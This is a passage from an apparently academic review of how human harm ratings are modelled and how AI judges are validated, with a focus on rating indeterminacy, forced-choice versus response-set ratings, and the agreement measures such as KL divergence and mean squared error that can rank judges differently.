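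The objection about misfit therefore applies more to the basic model than to the whole approach. But an analyst who adds interaction terms must know which differences to look for. Kennedy and colleagues also used fit statistics to help remove raters who seemed to give poor-quality labels. This can catch careless raters, but it may also remove consistent raters who merely disagree with the majority. The ordering score can be calculated without specifying interactions, and it shows at which grades a group departs from the reference, though not why.

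A model can also have several scales. Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, had ten people label 3,000 comments on immigration as racist or not. Individual raters called between 379 and 1,575 comments racist. The model groups raters into clusters, each with its own scale, and infers the number of clusters from the data. It found two, whose severity scores for the same comments correlated at 0.60. Each comment therefore gets one score per cluster, without any assumption that the clusters follow demographic lines. However, the labels had only two levels, and ten raters are too few to show what views exist in a population.

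### Selecting raters by responsiveness

Mishra and colleagues propose using their scores to choose raters. A developer would pick the most responsive raters from every demographic group, then use those raters' grades to build training sets with items of varying severity. Mishra and colleagues warn against using the metrics to exclude groups with low scores, and recommend qualitative research into why groups differ.

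Selecting raters within each group keeps every group in the data, but it can still remove a point of view. Suppose half the members of a group order harms as the guidelines do, and the other half consider stereotypes much worse than the guidelines suggest. Keeping only the half that is most responsive, as measured against the guidelines, would preserve the group's share of raters but drop the view that made its feedback different. This may be acceptable if the developer wants people who apply the guidelines reliably, but it defeats the purpose if the developer wants to learn what the guidelines miss.

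The proposal also needs more ratings per person than DIVE has. By majority vote, the trained raters called 24 per cent of the images unsafe, so a person who graded 50 images saw about 12 unsafe ones. That is few enough that an individual's separation score has a standard error of roughly 0.09, and luck would partly determine who scored highest. Giving all candidates the same, larger set of images would reduce this error. Mishra and colleagues did not train a model on the grades of selected raters, so we don't yet know whether this kind of selection improves a model.

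When a group scores low against the crowd, Mishra and colleagues recommend inspecting the items on which it differs before deciding how to use its grades. If those items show that the group has a distinct view of harm, the developer can include them in the reward model's training data with suitable weights. When ordering scores are low, they also suggest encouraging raters to use the full scale. This could raise the score of someone who uses only 0 and 4, but the extra grades would be useful only if that person sees intermediate degrees of harm.

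Demographic groups may be too coarse for some uses. Kumar and colleagues adjusted the score at which an existing toxicity classifier flags a comment. Setting a separate cut-off for each demographic group improved accuracy by 22 per cent, while setting one for each person improved it by 86 per cent on average. A platform that lets users filter comments can use personal cut-offs, but a developer who trains one model for everyone still has to decide whose view of severity the training data should represent.

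## Choosing an AI judge when more than one rating is defensible

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so evaluators often have a language model grade the outputs instead. They usually choose this AI judge by testing several candidates on a sample that people have also rated and keeping the one that agrees most with the human ratings. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compares 54 AI judges this way, using 1,994 samples, each rated by three expert annotators.

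Researchers still commonly check AI judges against combined human labels. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) checks them against the combined labels of five experts. On a graded score, one judge came within one level of the experts' combined label in 98.5 per cent of 135 cases. Its weighted kappa with the experts was 0.84, within the range of 0.74 to 0.90 for pairs of experts.

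Such checks assume that each output has one correct rating, which the combined label estimates. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examine what happens when a rater finds several ratings reasonable but must pick one. They later call this condition rating indeterminacy. For example, someone who reads "You're such an idiot" without knowing whether a friend wrote it could defend both "toxic" and "not toxic". Here a single person accepts both answers, whereas demographic groups may disagree because their members see harm differently.

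### Forced choices and response sets

Raters pick the one option that fits best on a forced-choice form, and every option that could reasonably apply on a response-set form. Suppose 100 raters judge whether a comment is toxic: 30 accept only "yes", 30 accept only "no" and 40 accept both. On a response-set form, 70 raters tick "yes" and 70 tick "no". On a forced-choice form, the result depends on which answer the 40 who accept both choose. If they split evenly, 50 per cent of raters answer "yes". If nine in ten of them pick "yes", the share is 30 + 36 = 66 per cent, even though the raters' views are the same.

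In the model of Guerdan and colleagues, each rater has a response set and picks one option from it. For a yes-or-no question this gives

P(pick "yes") = P(accept only "yes") + f × P(accept both),

where f is the chance that a rater who accepts both answers picks "yes". The full model adds an earlier step in which inattentive raters report the wrong set. It assumes that f is the same for all raters of an item. This is doubtful, because a cautious person may call a comment toxic whenever in doubt, while another gives the writer the benefit of the doubt.

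Forced choices alone do not show how many raters accept each answer. A forced share of 50 per cent for "yes" could come from the 100 raters above, from 50 who accept only "yes" and 50 who accept only "no", or from 100 who accept both and split evenly. The share who accept "yes" could therefore be anywhere from 50 to 100 per cent, and adding raters would not narrow that range. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the response sets only if every possible set has its own option on the form.

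### How the better judge can lose

Suppose four of the 40 undecided raters pick "toxic" and the other 36 pick "not toxic". An evaluator runs two AI judges many times on the same comment. Judge A gives the same mix of response sets as the raters, but when it accepts both labels, it picks "toxic" nine times in ten. Judge B never accepts both labels, and answers "toxic" in 34 per cent of runs.

| Summary of the ratings | People | Judge A | Judge B |
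|---|---|---|---|
| Most common forced choice | not toxic | toxic | not toxic |
| Share that pick "toxic" | 34% | 66% | 34% |
| Options accepted at least half the time | both | both | not toxic |
| Share that accept "toxic" | 70% | 70% | 34% |
| Share that accept "not toxic" | 70% | 70% | 66% |

Guerdan and colleagues compare measures of agreement based on each kind of summary. The hit rate, kappa and alpha compare the most common forced choices. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, compares the forced shares. Coverage counts a judge as right if its single answer is among the options that enough people accept, which is true of both judges here. Guerdan and colleagues favour the mean squared error between the acceptance shares in the last two rows, which is 0 for A and 0.36² + 0.04² = 0.13 for B.

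B scores higher than A on every measure based only on forced choices. But a platform that removes comments at least half of its raters could reasonably call toxic should remove this one, and it would do so only if it used A. If the platform wants to know what people say when they must pick one answer, B is the better judge. Guerdan and colleagues define good performance by what people would accept, so the case for their measure depends on whether the platform shares that aim.

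They also prove that two measures can rank all possible judges identically only if one always rises with the other. Forced shares and acceptance shares don't meet this condition, because a forced share of 34 per cent can occur with any acceptance share from 34 to 100 per cent. The proof needs only one item on which the measures conflict, so it shows reversals are possible but not how often they occur.

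### Eleven tasks with simulated human views

Guerdan and colleagues used existing human ratings for 11 tasks. Only one, on the toxicity of online comments, kept a graded scale, with the levels "very toxic", "toxic" and "not toxic". Four tasks came from SummEval, a dataset in which people graded summaries from 1 to 5 for relevance, coherence, consistency and fluency. The researchers converted grades of 4 or 5 to "yes" and lower grades to "no". Two tasks asked whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither, and the other four offered two options.

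Eight commercial language models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, served as judges. Each answered both forms ten times per item. The people had given only forced choices, so the researchers simulated their response sets with a parameter β, the chance that a rater who picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. This gives

share that accept "yes" = share that pick "yes" + β × share that pick "no".

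When the 40 undecided raters split evenly, 20 of the 50 people who pick "no" also accept "yes", so β is 0.4 and the acceptance share is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7. The researchers could measure β for the judges, and it ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 on the fluency task. They then tried values from the judges' range as β for the people.

The experiments therefore show what would follow if people resolved their doubts much as these judges do. The simulation also uses the same β for every item in a task, although doubt should be rare for clear cases and common for borderline ones. With β at 0.3, a comment that nobody calls toxic still gets an acceptance share of 30 per cent for "toxic".

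The published conversion tables also give a rater who picked "no" but would accept "yes" a response set that contains only "yes". This contradicts the model, in which people pick from their own set, and means that no simulated person accepts two options. The acceptance share for "yes" is still correct, but the share for "no" is too low, which affects the mean squared error if the code follows the tables.

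### How much worse the chosen judge can be

Guerdan and colleagues tested the judges on two uses, content filtering and prevalence estimation. A judge does well at content filtering if its acceptance shares lead to the same decisions to allow or remove outputs as people's do. It does well at prevalence estimation if it finds the same share of outputs above a cut-off as people's ratings do. They took the judge that each measure of agreement ranked highest and calculated how much worse it did on each use than the best available judge for that use.

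The final version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), covers the 11 tasks with nine judges and reports that judges chosen by standard validation performed up to 31 per cent worse than those chosen with response sets. An earlier version, with five judges and only the toxicity task, reported 34 per cent. Both figures are worst cases. The toxicity sample in the eight-judge experiments consisted of comments on which people disagreed, so the problem should be smaller for ordinary comments.

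Guerdan and colleagues say that changes in the ranking of judges are common across tasks, and they show the rankings for each task instead of a single rate of change. On one task about whether statements follow from a text, the same judge ranked best on both kappa and the prevalence test. On the fluency task, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the best KL divergence, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate prevalence estimate. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

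Indecision among the human raters cannot explain that example, because the researchers had set β to zero for them. The researchers calculated the KL divergence from the judges' forced choices but ran the prevalence test on their response sets. Evaluators could avoid this mismatch by using the same type of response to choose a judge and to apply it. The way the researchers converted the grades may also have contributed. People had graded fluency from 1 to 5, but the judges saw only "fluent" and "not fluent", each with a short definition. If the researchers had counted a 3 as fluent, a different judge might have matched the people best.

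Measures based on the most common answer selected poor judges even when β was small for the human raters. The better version of KL divergence stayed close to the mean squared error until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. The mean squared error selected the best judges throughout, but this is partly because it compares the same acceptance shares that the practical tests use. A more informative result is that the method worked almost as well with β estimated from a small sample as with its true value.

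### Neighbouring levels of a scale

The argument also applies to graded ratings, although the experiments used no more than three levels. A five-level scale has 31 possible response sets, too many to estimate from SummEval's eight ratings per summary, so Guerdan and colleagues reduced the scale to two levels. If raters accept only neighbouring levels, such as 3 and 4, the number of possible sets falls to 15.

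Suppose every human rater and the AI judge would accept either 3 or 4 as the grade for a summary, but each must give only one. If people pick 4 in 40 per cent of cases and the judge picks it in 90 per cent, their mean grades are 3.4 and 3.9. If 4 is the pass mark, the pass rates are 40 and 90 per cent. In a threshold model, the judge would seem to have a lower threshold between 3 and 4 than people do. Single grades alone cannot distinguish a judge with more lenient standards from one that accepts the same grades as people but more often picks the higher one.

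Weighted kappa penalises such differences only lightly, and the judge in this example would be within one level of the human grade every time. High agreement within one level, like the 98.5 per cent for the judge of scientific laws, is therefore good evidence that the judge makes few large errors, but it doesn't rule out a consistent lean. If the lean is the same size for every system, it may not change their ranking. It matters more when the evaluator applies a cut-off, or when the judge, if unsure, chooses the higher grade for one system's style and the lower grade for another's.

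### What a better check costs

Guerdan and colleagues recommend removing the forced choice where possible by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. The 100 raters would then report their 30, 30 and 40 split directly. If this is impractical, evaluators should collect response sets and compare acceptance shares. Response sets may require more thought from raters and so cost more to collect, though Guerdan and colleagues didn't report how long they take. The calculation needs no more computing than the usual measures.

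For an existing dataset of forced choices, they suggest collecting both kinds of answer for a small extra sample. They give the sample size as 100 paired ratings in one place and 200 in another. For 200 summaries with eight ratings each, 200 extra paired ratings would add about an eighth to the rating tasks. If 100 of the 200 raters picked the negative option and 30 of those also accepted the positive one, β would be 0.30 with a standard error of about 0.05. That estimate is precise enough to be useful, but it assumes β is the same for clear and borderline items.

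If only forced choices are available, Guerdan and colleagues recommend KL divergence, which has two directions:

KL(people, judge) = the sum over options of h × log(h/j),

where h and j are the shares of people and of the judge's runs that pick an option. This direction heavily penalises a judge that almost never gives an answer many people give. Swapping h and j penalises a judge for often giving an answer that people rarely give. The main text recommends the first direction, but the caption to the extended results reports that the first performed poorly and the second well. An evaluator therefore cannot rely on this recommendation without a sample of response sets to test it on.

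### Whether a clearer rubric would be enough

How much better instructions help depends on why more than one rating is defensible. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, an earlier workshop paper, distinguishes ambiguity, where raters lack context such as the speaker's intent, from vagueness, where a concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined. A rubric can reduce vagueness by stating, for example, whether quoting an insult counts as toxic. It can't supply missing context, such as whether two people in a comment thread are friends, but it can tell raters what to assume when they don't know.

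Guerdan and colleagues agree that more context and more specific rubrics help, but doubt that these can always leave only one defensible rating for qualities such as helpfulness. A stricter rubric can also change what the ratings measure. If raters must call every unclear insult toxic, they may agree perfectly, but their answers no longer show what they would have found acceptable. Such ratings are useful for checking whether a judge applies a company's policy, but less useful for learning how users would react.

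Adding options has limits on a graded scale too. Putting a "between" option at each of the four boundaries of a five-level scale turns it into a nine-level scale, and some raters will hesitate between "4" and "between 4 and 5". The smaller steps make each forced choice less harmful, but raters still have to make them.

### Doubt, noise and disagreement among judges

A judge's answers may vary between runs even if it would accept only one option. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) documents inconsistency in AI judges' own ratings across text-generation tasks. If a judge answers "toxic" in five runs out of ten, the split could come from random variation in its output or from a comment that supports both readings. Asking the judge for a response set, which lists every answer it would accept, helps to separate these causes, although the sets can also vary between runs.

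An evaluator who uses several AI judges still needs a human check. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges were reasonably consistent with themselves but disagreed substantially with one another, and that how much they agreed varied with the safety criterion and the language. A panel's majority verdict can therefore depend on which judges are on it.

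*BayesJudge* (2026) offers a statistical alternative to a single correct label by separating conflicting judgements from people and AI judges into item ambiguity, rater noise and the effect of response order. In tests on SummEval, its uncertainty estimates correlated significantly with human disagreement. These estimates can help an evaluator find contested items, but people may disagree because each is sure of a different answer or because many find several answers acceptable. To distinguish these cases, the evaluator has to ask raters which other grades they would have accepted.
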